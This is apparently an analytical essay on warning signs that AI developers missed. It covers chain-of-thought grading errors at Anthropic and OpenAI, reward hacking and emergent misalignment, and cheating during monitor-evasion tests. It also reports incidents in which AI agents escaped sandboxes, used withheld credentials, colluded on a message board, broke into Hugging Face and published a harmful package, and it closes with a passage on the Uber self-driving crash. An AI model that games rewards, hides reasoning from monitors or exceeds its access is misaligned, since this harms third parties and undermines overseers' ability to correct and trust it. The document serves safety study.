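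GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they tried it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress the creatures. The instruction left the model itself unchanged, and OpenAI published a command to remove it for anyone who liked them.

The increase in GPT-5.5 is good evidence that the habit no longer depended on the personality. It is less certain how much each route contributed, because OpenAI has not reported training a version on the same data with the creatures removed. The company writes only that the combined evidence "suggests" that the habit spread from the Nerdy training.

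#### Whether it mattered

Few ignored glitches are documented this completely. OpenAI has published the early count, its reason for not investigating further, the probable cause and what followed. But the direct consequence was trivial. A new model used some silly words too often, and staff spent time finding out why.

The case matters mainly because the same process could spread a worse habit, since it doesn't depend on what the word means. If a reward slightly favoured answers that sounded too certain or agreed with the user, those answers could pass into the next model's training data. A developer who removed the faulty reward might then believe the problem was over, even though the answers were still in the data.

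A harmful habit would meet more resistance, however. Other rewards may lower the score of a wrong or dangerous answer, evaluations may detect it, and developers may filter it out before they reuse the text. The goblin habit faced almost none of these checks, because no one had a reason to penalise it, so it shows only that a habit can spread when nothing opposes it. The GPT-4o update is evidence that such checks can also fail, since OpenAI believes the update weakened the reward that had been restraining sycophancy.

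Mentions of goblins were also unusually easy to find. Staff could search billions of words for them, count them by model and personality, and sort training outputs by whether they contained one. Flattery is harder to measure because no keyword identifies it. Someone has to decide what an honest answer would have been and compare the model's reply with that. OpenAI's release process lacked this kind of test in April 2025.

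## Graders that read the model's reasoning by mistake

Anthropic and OpenAI have both accidentally given some graders the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Anthropic disclosed several such errors between February and May 2026, and OpenAI disclosed its own in May. The reward behind the goblins, by contrast, scored the text it was meant to score but favoured the wrong thing in it.

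Developers read a model's reasoning, or have another model read it, because it often reveals cheating that the answer doesn't. This check stops working if training rewards the model for reasoning that looks good. Suppose a model is filling in an expense report and one receipt is missing. It can report the gap or make up a figure, and the grader can't recognise a made-up figure unless the model mentions it in its reasoning.

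| What the model does | What its reasoning mentions | Reward if the grader receives only the report | Reward if it also receives the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the gap | The missing receipt | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Makes up a figure | The made-up figure | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Makes up a figure | Nothing about it | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A grader that receives only the report is flawed because it rewards made-up figures. But it gives the model no reason to avoid mentioning in its reasoning that it made them up, so a person who reads the reasoning can discover the problem and fix the grader. If the grader also receives the reasoning, the model earns the highest reward by making up figures without mentioning it there. The developer then finds fewer and fewer mentions of made-up figures and may conclude that the model has stopped making them up.

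Even when no grader reads the reasoning, training favours reasoning that leads to good answers. Grading the reasoning itself also rewards how it reads.

Ungraded reasoning is not a full record either. Anthropic writes in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the risks from its model Claude Mythos Preview, that it has "little confidence" that any leading model's reasoning is complete and accurate. It claims only that a model can do limited work in producing a single token, so the model has to write out its steps when a problem takes many in sequence. If this is right, grading is most likely to remove remarks that the model doesn't need to solve the problem, such as a passing mention of a shortcut.

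### Anthropic's errors

In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card (the document that describes a model and its safety tests) for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it still did not train on the chain of thought. Parts of the training for some earlier Claude models could in principle have penalised unwanted content in the reasoning. Anthropic did not use those parts for Opus 4.5 or its successor, Opus 4.6.

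Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, reports that a technical error let the model's reasoning affect the reward in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes (single attempts at a task). In all of these episodes, a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse, and a disproportionate share of them came late in training.

That is fewer than one episode in 10,000, but the reasoning in such cases is likely to contain things a grader would mark down. Late in training, there are also fewer updates left to reverse an effect.

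A few days later, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on the same model said that the company's training gives models no direct incentive to write their reasoning in a certain style.

On April 7, Anthropic disclosed a much larger error. During the training of Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected customers, the code that computes rewards had access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of episodes. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of STEM problems. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic gave no percentages for those models.

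So when Anthropic reported the small error in February, the larger one had already affected the same model. The April document repeats the statement from the *Sabotage Risk Report* but adds the word "generally", which allows for exceptions.

Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly affected how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers it plausible that the model became somewhat better at keeping secrets or at reasoning without writing its thoughts down.

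The April document also mentions that Anthropic had trained Mythos Preview on some examples based on transcripts from earlier models, and that the filters that selected these examples could read the reasoning. As with the goblins, a small preference in selecting examples can pass a habit on to the next model.

### Whether the graders used what they received

Giving a grader access to a model's reasoning doesn't by itself change the model. If a program receives the reasoning but only checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total, the reasoning doesn't affect the reward. One objection to the concern about Mythos Preview is that the affected tasks were mostly of this kind. A grader that only checks whether the model clicked the right button or solved an equation has no obvious use for the reasoning.

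But according to Anthropic, the graders sometimes included preference models, which predict what people would like, as well as simple programs. A preference model that receives the whole transcript may well lower the score if the reasoning mentions a plan to cut corners, even when its main job is to judge the finished work. Anthropic accepts that the error "would have applied some supervision" to the reasoning.

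The objection is therefore probably right about some of the episodes and wrong about others. The share in which the reasoning changed the reward is between zero and 8%, and the published figures don't narrow that range.

### The charge of inadequate process

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research was less concerned about these particular models than about how the errors had happened. It argued that if Anthropic can't be confident that training follows its plan, the company's safety assessments "will become untrustworthy". Redwood repeats this argument in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, which is mainly about OpenAI. It also expects such mistakes to become more common as developers hand over more of their work to AI systems.

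Anthropic had conceded part of this in April. It wrote that the errors in training and elsewhere that it found while developing Mythos Preview did not pose significant safety risks for a model of that ability, but that they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient" for more capable models.

The larger error would have been easy to find by checking what the graders received. In a random sample of 100 episodes from the whole of training, about eight would have shown the reasoning being passed to a grader. The chance of a sample containing no such episodes is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about one in 4,000. A program can do a similar check on many more episodes by replacing the reasoning in finished episodes, leaving everything else unchanged, and recomputing the reward. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, the grader is using the reasoning.

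The small error was much harder to catch by sampling episodes. At a rate of one in 10,000, a sample of 100 episodes has only a 1% chance of including an affected one, and a 95% chance would take about 30,000 episodes. Anthropic had already found this harder-to-catch error when it reported on Opus 4.6 in February.

### Later Claude models

The error also occurred in the training of Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, affecting 7.8% of episodes. In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reported that "technical errors" had again exposed the reasoning, in about 0.1% of episodes. Anthropic responded by testing whether the reasoning had become harder to monitor.

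One test measured how well models could control their reasoning by having them answer difficult exam questions while following a simple instruction about that reasoning, such as not to mention a certain word. A model that does this well might also be able to leave out information that a monitor needs. Opus 4.8 often failed and had one of the lowest scores among the Claude models tested, which is reassuring.

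The scores don't establish whether the exposure did damage. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, both affected by the larger error, had the highest average scores, but Opus 4.7 had almost the same exposure as Mythos Preview and scored lower. The models also differ in many other ways.

Another test used mathematics and physics questions with only a few known solution methods. A second model judged how often the reasoning for correct answers mentioned one of those methods. Opus 4.8 did about as well as other recent Claude models. This is weak evidence on the main concern, because a grader would be less likely to penalise a model for mentioning a theorem than for admitting that it had guessed.

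Anthropic had also tested whether the model's reasoning contained a hidden code, for example in the choice between bullet points and numbers. It trained one copy of Opus 4.6's base model on about 11,000 of Opus 4.6's own reasoning texts and another on paraphrases of them, which should destroy any such code. The two copies did about equally well on competition mathematics, so the original wording probably contained no useful hidden code. The test couldn't detect reasoning the model left out, because the paraphrases left it out too. It may also have missed effects of the small error, which occurred mostly near the end of training, because the texts came from a version of Opus 4.6 saved before training had finished.

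### A drop that already had an explanation

A result from the SHADE-Arena test could have been an early sign of the larger error. In this test, a model has to complete an ordinary task and also a harmful side task that it has been told to hide from a monitor. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning in 74% of cases, compared with 26% for Opus 4.6.

The February system card interprets this as a real improvement in the model's ability to avoid detection. Anthropic suggested two possible causes. Both models had learned from reasoning written by earlier models, and both sometimes wrote reasoning-like text in their answers, where graders could legitimately score it. Training on the answers might also have changed the reasoning.

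Both explanations are plausible, and Anthropic still gives them. But it offered them two months before disclosing that graders had been able to read the reasoning itself on a larger scale. The drop doesn't prove that this exposure had an effect, since a more capable model may just be better at the test. The episode shows how a sufficient explanation can make another cause easy to miss, as when Anthropic's engineers fixed a rounding error and left the compiler bug behind it in place.

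When Mythos Preview's reasoning was long, it completed the side task undetected about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. But it was worse than Opus 4.6 at keeping a password secret in a long conversation. Anthropic concluded that the model may be better at controlling what its reasoning contains, though still not good at it. It had "moderate confidence" that monitoring would be reliable in most situations.

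### OpenAI's scan of past training

According to Redwood Research, which reviewed a draft of the disclosure, OpenAI found its error by building a system that automatically detects when training grades the chain of thought, and running it on past training runs. OpenAI found that some graders, which were language models that read and scored transcripts, had received the reasoning of several recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the episodes.

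OpenAI concluded that the error was unlikely to have made the models' reasoning much harder to monitor. It gave two main lines of evidence.

OpenAI compared scores from graders with and without access to the model's reasoning. These scores agreed about as often as scores from two graders that both lacked the reasoning but had slightly different instructions. Access to the reasoning therefore had no easily measurable effect.

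OpenAI scores how much a reader can learn from a model's reasoning, and this score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected. This comparison is more convincing because it can separate the error's effect from other changes during training. OpenAI did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

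Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI. It estimated that the investigation removed 80% of the extra worry the news would otherwise have caused about releasing these models. A large, obvious effect had been plausible, and the evidence rules it out.

### Effects too small to measure

Even a small effect could still matter because training runs are large. Suppose that two graders without access to the reasoning disagree on 3% of episodes just because their instructions differ. If access to the reasoning changes the score in another 1%, a comparison between graders with and without access could easily miss it.

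An effect of that size could still add up. Redwood guesses that the whole training run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If the affected grader scored 1.5% of them and the reasoning changed its score 1% of the time, then

0.015 × 0.01 × 10¹³ = 1.5 × 10⁹

so the reasoning would have influenced the reward for about 1.5 billion tokens. Redwood thinks this could be more training than in almost any published experiment on how quickly such pressure damages reasoning. The real size is a commercial secret, so outsiders can't replace the guess with a figure.

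The effect could also be concentrated in rare cases. Redwood imagines a model whose reasoning mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and a grader that lowers the reward only in those. That is 1.5 in 100,000 of all episodes (the review's figure is ten times too high). The model might learn to omit such remarks and otherwise reason as before. OpenAI's score would then stay the same, because it measures other things.

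Redwood estimated perhaps a 3% chance that the error had suppressed remarks of this kind or other concerning ones. OpenAI's staff told Redwood that they considered this unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. Redwood noted that the staff may have read enough transcripts to know.

Even in this scenario, monitoring would keep much of its value, because if the model later tried to do something damaging, its reasoning would probably still show it. But developers would lose an early warning that the model had bad aims.

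OpenAI had also tested how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning. In all but one experiment, the grading affected more samples than in any released model, and it still did not change the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. Redwood found this compelling for those properties, but asked for experiments that directly test rare remarks about a model's aims, which might change at a different speed.

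How reassuring this is depends on how much you trust OpenAI. Redwood thought the conclusion looked very reasonable if the unpublished details were favourable, but "absolutely not convincing" to someone who suspects that OpenAI chose its evidence selectively. OpenAI did add answers to Redwood's most important questions before publication.

Redwood also warned against focusing too much on this one error. Developers train new models on text from old ones, and rewarding a model's answers can also change its reasoning. Either could plausibly do more to make reasoning unreliable than a grader that read the reasoning in 1.5% of episodes.

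### Whether the first error was discounted

OpenAI's error probably counts as undetected, since nobody is known to have seen a sign of it before the scan. Anthropic's is closer to an ignored glitch, because people at the company knew about the February exposure, which looked small, and the same kind of fault then turned up in one model after another.

This is less clear than it sounds, because the larger error had already affected Opus 4.6 when Anthropic published the smaller one, so it was not a new mistake made after a warning. Whether a wider search in February could have protected Mythos Preview depends on how much of its training was still to come. Opus 4.8 is better evidence that the problem outlasted its discovery, because Anthropic released it seven weeks after the April disclosure. But its exposure was about one-eightieth that of Mythos Preview, which suggests that Anthropic had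 fixed most of the fault.

Nobody at Anthropic is known to have argued that the first error could be left alone. The company may have searched for more cases and missed them, for instance by looking only for the same bug in similar tasks. It may also have given the matter low priority, since it didn't consider reasoning a reliable guide to harmful intent. The recurrence is good evidence that the February response was too narrow, but it doesn't show which of these explanations is correct.

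Nobody has traced a harmful action, or a failure to catch one, to graded reasoning at either company. The documented problem is that these models' reasoning is now weaker evidence of what they intend. If it contains no sign of bad intent, training may have removed the sign. Correcting the graders doesn't guarantee that later models will avoid the problem, because some of them will learn from text that the affected models wrote.

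## Small cheats in training and larger ones in use

Reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways developers catch reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Suppose a model in training has to write a function that sorts names alphabetically. The grader runs five tests and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass. The model can't get names with accents to sort properly, so the fifth test fails. It deletes that test, the other four pass, and it earns the full reward for a function that still sorts names with accents incorrectly.

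Impossible tasks reinforce cheating most strongly. GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group. Suppose one answer in a group of eight cheats successfully and four of the seven honest answers also succeed. The cheat then has an advantage of 0.77. If the task is impossible and all seven honest answers fail, the cheat's advantage rises to 2.65. It is also the only answer with a positive advantage, so cheating is the only behaviour that training can reinforce.

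The obvious repair for an engineer who finds the deleted test is to store the tests where the model can't change them. The cheat then looks like evidence of a flaw in the task, because the model only did what the reward encouraged. In its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says its staff usually respond to reward hacks by looking for the root cause, such as a wrong reward or a weakness in the task's design, and patching it.

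Patching is right, but it only prevents further rewards. It doesn't undo the changes that earlier rewards made to the model's weights, just as removing the goblin reward did not remove the goblins. Those changes may be narrow, so that the model deletes tests in similar tasks but otherwise behaves normally, or broad, so that it treats any restriction as an obstacle to a high score.

### Models that developers allowed to cheat

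Anthropic tested the broad possibility by deliberately training models that cheat, and published the results in November 2025 as *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the researchers trained an experimental model on real coding tasks from the development of Claude. The model went on to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to do any of this. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training rewards one narrow kind of bad behaviour and other kinds, possibly worse, appear elsewhere.

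Anthropic wrote in the April risk update that it had managed to produce misaligned models, but that small changes to its normal training did not readily make a model coherently or subtly misaligned. It also warned that the study had used Claude Sonnet 4 models, which are much less capable than Mythos Preview.

One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the cheat is allowed. A model that deletes a test with permission is following its instructions, so rewarding it no longer reinforces disobedience. If the method works, it keeps the cheating from spreading to other behaviour, but it doesn't stop the cheating itself. Anthropic uses it as a backup for cheats that its other checks miss, though it can also interfere with those checks. When Anthropic tested its training monitors on a set of realistic reward hacks, they caught about 90%. One of the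 hacks they missed had been described as permissible by an inoculation prompt, which is why they missed it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes a second experiment. Researchers trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments, each made up of a task, its tools and its grader. In each environment, a model had cheated during an actual training run, or reviewers had found that one could. The researchers then put the trained model into simulated scenarios, some based on recent security incidents.

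The model broke out of its simulated test computer and attacked simulated systems belonging to its developer and other companies. It would also tamper with its own reward, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat. The same model before this training did not behave as badly in the cybersecurity simulations, nor did several of Anthropic's public models.

The comparison with the earlier version is good evidence that the training caused the change. But all 80 environments were open to cheating, whereas Anthropic found problems of any kind in somewhat over 10% of environments in normal training. The experiment shows that a great deal of cheating can make a model dangerous, but not how much difference the ordinary amount makes.

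### What training had shown about Mythos Preview

Anthropic took one early signal about Mythos Preview seriously. In February 2026, staff noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a checkpoint from before the habits formed, and changed the environments. Going back to the checkpoint removed what the model had already learned, which a patch would not have done.

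Other cheats got a weaker response. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of the training and had Claude Opus 4.6 summarise them for researchers to review. The rates of the most worrying behaviour, published in the model's system card, were low:

| Behaviour | Share of training episodes |
|---|---|
| Tried to get around limits on network access | about 0.05% |
| Succeeded, and downloaded data that made the task easier | about 0.01% |
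| Gained extra access to its computer after a block | about 0.2% |

In a sample of 300,000 episodes, these rates would produce about 150 attempts to get around the network limits, 30 successes and 600 cases of extra access. The behaviour was therefore rare but not hard to find. In every case Anthropic saw, the model used its network access only to complete the task.

Anthropic made an early version available to its staff on February 24. For the first time, it held a 24-hour safety review beforehand, which found no sign of coherent misaligned goals. A few dozen significant incidents followed, nearly all of them with early versions:

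- A researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation. It stopped similar evaluations belonging to everyone else as well, despite specific warnings to be careful.
- While preparing some code for an employee, it published internal technical material on a public website.
- It repeatedly searched for login details that staff had deliberately withheld, and in several cases it found and used them.
- In a test, a simulated user told it to escape from a sealed computer and contact the researcher in charge. It did so, and then, without being asked, posted details of the method on several public websites.

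In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, early versions also tried to conceal an action that they appeared to recognise as forbidden.

Anthropic wrote that it had not been aware of this level of risk when it first gave staff the model. While monitoring training, it had seen "some loosely-analogous forms of reward hacking", which caused some concern, but it was unclear what they meant for real use. This account is unusually direct about who had the signal, when they had it and why they did not act on it.

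"Loosely" is fair for some of the incidents. Stopping a colleague's evaluation, for example, doesn't closely resemble any cheat in the table. But the word is too weak for the escape from the sealed computer, where, according to the system card, the model used the same technique as in its network cheats during training.

The 24-hour review was poorly suited to finding such behaviour. The worst incidents happened in long working sessions on networked computers, which are hard to imitate in Anthropic's automated tests. These incidents were also rare, and Anthropic's standard audit runs only about 2,300 test sessions per model.

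The test results were also reassuring, since the final Mythos Preview cheated less often on impossible coding tasks than any earlier Claude model. Anthropic attributes the greater danger to the model's ability and to how people used it, with more access and less supervision. If a model misbehaves half as often per task as its predecessor but does four times as many unsupervised tasks, incidents double.

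#### Flags that reviewers dismissed

The case meets the first three tests for an ignored glitch, but it is less certain that the cheating caused the incidents. In April, Anthropic judged that they were mainly accidental side effects of training in general, although rewards for similar behaviour might have contributed. Anthropic had added training environments that penalised destructive shortcuts and unauthorised access, and later versions of the model behaved much better. This suggests that the original training did too little to discourage such behaviour, which could be true whether or not the cheating also contributed.

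By August, the company considered the cheats more important. It wrote that environments that allow cheating, or that a model can't solve without it, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. It also reported that by spring 2026 its teams were producing environments faster than its systems could check them, and that a person had to rule on each one the automated monitors flagged. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

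In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process, partly because it had discovered that some training had accidentally graded the model's reasoning. During the freeze, it found problems in more than 10% of environments, including broken tasks, wrong settings, and opportunities to cheat.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can find and use security flaws in software. It had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to have no contact with one another or with the internet. Many got around both limits, and some then broke into the computers of Hugging Face, the company behind the Transformers library.

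Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the transcripts. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

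The attack began as an attempt to cheat on a test. In ExploitGym, an agent has to retrieve a secret piece of text by using a particular flaw in a program, but in many tasks that flaw can't lead to the text. Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the text without using the flaw. But they expected the grader to read their transcripts and reject any answer they had not obtained in the intended way, so they attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find clues about how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated text and received full marks.

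OpenAI's own technical report, published the same day, August 26, found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents eventually ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

#### The signs from May to July

OpenAI's report also lists what its staff had seen beforehand.

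| Date | Sign | Who had it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An agent using a message board, and agents on the internet without permission | An internal team | No action described |
| June 27 | Alert about agents probing the internal network | On-call responders | Traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | Agents in control of an internal server that supplied software packages | Incident responders | Took the server offline, cancelled the agents' access and fixed the flaw |

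The habit had begun in training. On May 8, an agent received a spreadsheet task that required files from the internet. It couldn't reach the internet directly, so it tried to do so through the package server. Four days later, an agent in a similar position left a note on that server asking whether anyone had the file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI appears to have reconstructed these first steps afterwards, so they don't count as early signals, but its staff did see the resulting message board in May.

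The decision on June 27 is the clearest case of discounting a warning. The responders knew that agents in a security test were communicating and using a shared server to move through the network, but they let the run continue. The report gives no reason for this. Perhaps they expected such a test to produce hacking, and so took an alert about hacking as a sign that the test was working.

The July response was much stronger, but it treated the incident as a server flaw. Incident-response leaders did not know about the message board or why it mattered, even though on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier. OpenAI restarted its security evaluations on July 7. The next day, agents set up a new message board, and on July 9 one of them used a different flaw to reach the internet.

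On July 20, four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in, OpenAI connected its agents with it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

This case comes close to passing all four tests. The fault looked small enough in June for the evaluation to continue, named groups of staff had the signals, and the break-in arose from the same evaluation. The main gap is that the reason for continuing in June is unknown. Stopping that run also might not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI might have restarted the evaluation later with the same tasks.

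#### What OpenAI found in the training

OpenAI then searched the training of the models involved. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. In another, an agent had to make a post on a test website show a particular time, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent took over the computer it was running on, changed the time and received a reward too.

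Cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the attack, and probing of systems outside the task also increased in at least one of them. The message board and the route to the internet were also available during part of the research model's training. Training had therefore already rewarded behavior close to some of what the agents did in July.

Reviewers made these findings after the attack, when they had better search methods and knew what to look for. As far as is known, nobody noticed the trend at the time. METR's investigators can't confirm the trend because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training.

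OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario", produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. That description is hard to accept for what happened in July, because agents in the same evaluation had taken control of the same kind of server while using a message board on June 26, less than two weeks earlier. The combination may have been a surprise the first time, but OpenAI had records of it when it restarted the tests.

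### Four break-ins during Claude's evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On July 30 it reported three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems during security evaluations, and it later found a fourth. In all four, the instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but the outside company that built the evaluations had left the connection open by mistake.

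Anthropic considers the incident with Claude Mythos 5 the most serious. The model published a harmful package in a public software library that programmers use, and 15 systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target in its exercise. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped after identifying them as real.

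Anthropic at first said the incidents were closer to operational failures, because Claude's reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. It withdrew this explanation in September, after researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged that harm was more likely but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies given the same evidence without the rest of the transcript were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards whatever allowed it to continue.

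The earlier signs were milder. Anthropic's staff had described reckless actions by Mythos Preview, and had reported that Claude Fable 5 justified fixing prices in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical. They published these findings and made some changes to training. But they had never tested models on a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and couldn't be solved within its limits.

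There is no record of anyone seeing a sign of these break-ins and dismissing it. The fourth happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not discover it until August. The company had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the tests had finished.

### Whether small cheats predict larger ones

One interpretation of these cases is that training that rewards small cheats makes a model generally willing to break limits for a score, and that a capable enough model will then break important limits. The other is that each incident had its own causes, such as an open internet connection or an impossible task, and resembles the earlier cheats only in hindsight.

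Anthropic's experiment with 80 environments is the best evidence for a general tendency, because the same model behaved better before the training. OpenAI's finding that cheating rose during training is weaker evidence for it, because many other things change as a model trains, and a more capable model will succeed at more cheats even if it is no more likely to try them.

The main evidence that small and larger cheats have separate causes comes from changing a model's circumstances without changing its weights. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI's models attacked systems outside the task less than 1% as often when they were given the instructions and software that its coding product Codex normally uses. But the models may still have an underlying tendency to cheat that the instructions hold back.

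Anthropic's search for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning is also evidence for separate causes. The bias appeared in some training transcripts but did not become more common as training went on, and Anthropic found no single root cause. The company has said that cheating in training is not the only cause of its own incidents or of those at other companies.

Both readings are probably partly right, and the balance may differ between cases. At OpenAI, the link between training and the attack is fairly direct, since agents had earned rewards for similar behaviour. In the Claude incidents, the open connection and misleading instructions explain how the models reached real systems, but they don't explain why Mythos 5 continued despite the evidence.

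Even if small cheats lead to larger ones, the presence of cheating alone is a poor warning. According to OpenAI, all current leading models hack their rewards, but most of them have not attacked another company. The kind of cheating is probably more informative than the total amount. In one of the training runs behind the July attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, while more serious forms of it, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply.

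## A self-driving car that kept changing its mind about a pedestrian

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A software fault contributed to her death. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software. An employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but she was looking down at her phone.

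The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated the crash. Most of what the public knows about the crash comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and the technical reports behind it.

### How the software lost track of her

Uber's software dealt with other road users in four steps:

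1. Radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distances with laser light) detected an object.
2. The software labelled it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown.
3. The label determined the object's likely goal. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along that lane.
4. The software combined the goal with the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

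The fault, described in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, was that the software stopped using an object's earlier positions whenever the object's label changed.

A single position doesn't indicate which way something is moving. The software needs at least two to calculate a speed:

v = (x₂ − x₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

Suppose a woman is 3 metres from the kerb, and half a second later she is 3.7 metres from it. Her speed is 0.7/0.5, or 1.4 metres per second, so in another three seconds she will be 7.9 metres out, perhaps in front of a car. If the software discards the first position, it can't calculate her speed, and its best estimate is that she will still be at 3.7 metres.

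Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. She was crossing from the car's left, and the car was in the right-hand lane.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and other | Switched between standing still and along the left lane |
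| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

Each time the label changed, the software usually treated the pedestrian as a new, motionless object. When a label lasted, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, beside the car. It did not predict that she would enter the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. At 1.5 seconds before impact, when she was already partly in the car's lane, it planned to steer around her on the right, the direction she was walking.

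The changing labels don't explain everything. The label stayed at "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, so the software had about a second of the pedestrian's movements to work with, but it still predicted that she would follow the lane, as most bicycles in a traffic lane do. The goal attached to the label was also part of the problem, and keeping her full history might not have been enough without a better set of goals.

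### Pedestrians away from a crosswalk

The right label might not have solved the problem either. Uber's software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only when they were near a crosswalk, and the nearest one was 380 feet away. Elsewhere, the software could predict a crossing only from the person's observed movement, and only while the label stayed at "pedestrian".

In one passage, the NTSB writes that the software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk, but its detailed description implies that the software could recognise pedestrians anywhere and didn't expect them to cross in the middle of a block. The second account is more plausible because it explains how the software could sometimes predict such a crossing.

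Uber knew that people jaywalked. Its training for operators, the employees who supervised the cars, covered jaywalkers and used motorised dummy pedestrians. Vasquez and other operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the software was driving. By the time of the crash, Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. It is not publicly known whether someone at Uber decided to leave jaywalkers out of the software for the time being or nobody thought to include them.

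### A one-second delay before braking

When the software finally predicted a collision, it did not brake. Uber had added a delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. Any automatic brake involves a trade-off between false alarms and missed hazards, and Uber relied on the operator to deal with the missed ones.

The delay applied in an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or for a very sudden change in braking. The software then delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It gave the operator no warning during that second. If the danger remained, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only when this would prevent the collision completely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently.

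In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react. Vasquez had looked up less than a second earlier. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and did not brake until after the impact.

The recorded speeds make it possible to estimate what the delay cost. When it began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 43 mph, or 19.3 metres per second. The distance a car needs to stop is

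d = v² / 2a

where v is its speed and a is its deceleration. At Uber's limit of 7 m/s², this comes to 27 metres, so the software could no longer stop the car in time.

Braking without the delay would still have made the impact less severe, but the benefit would have been smaller because the software could increase its braking by only 5 m/s² each second and needed more than a second to reach full force. By a rough calculation, the car would still have reached Herzberg at 30 mph or more, compared with a little over 20 mph under the limit of 20 m/s² each second that Uber later adopted.

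#### The brake that Uber switched off

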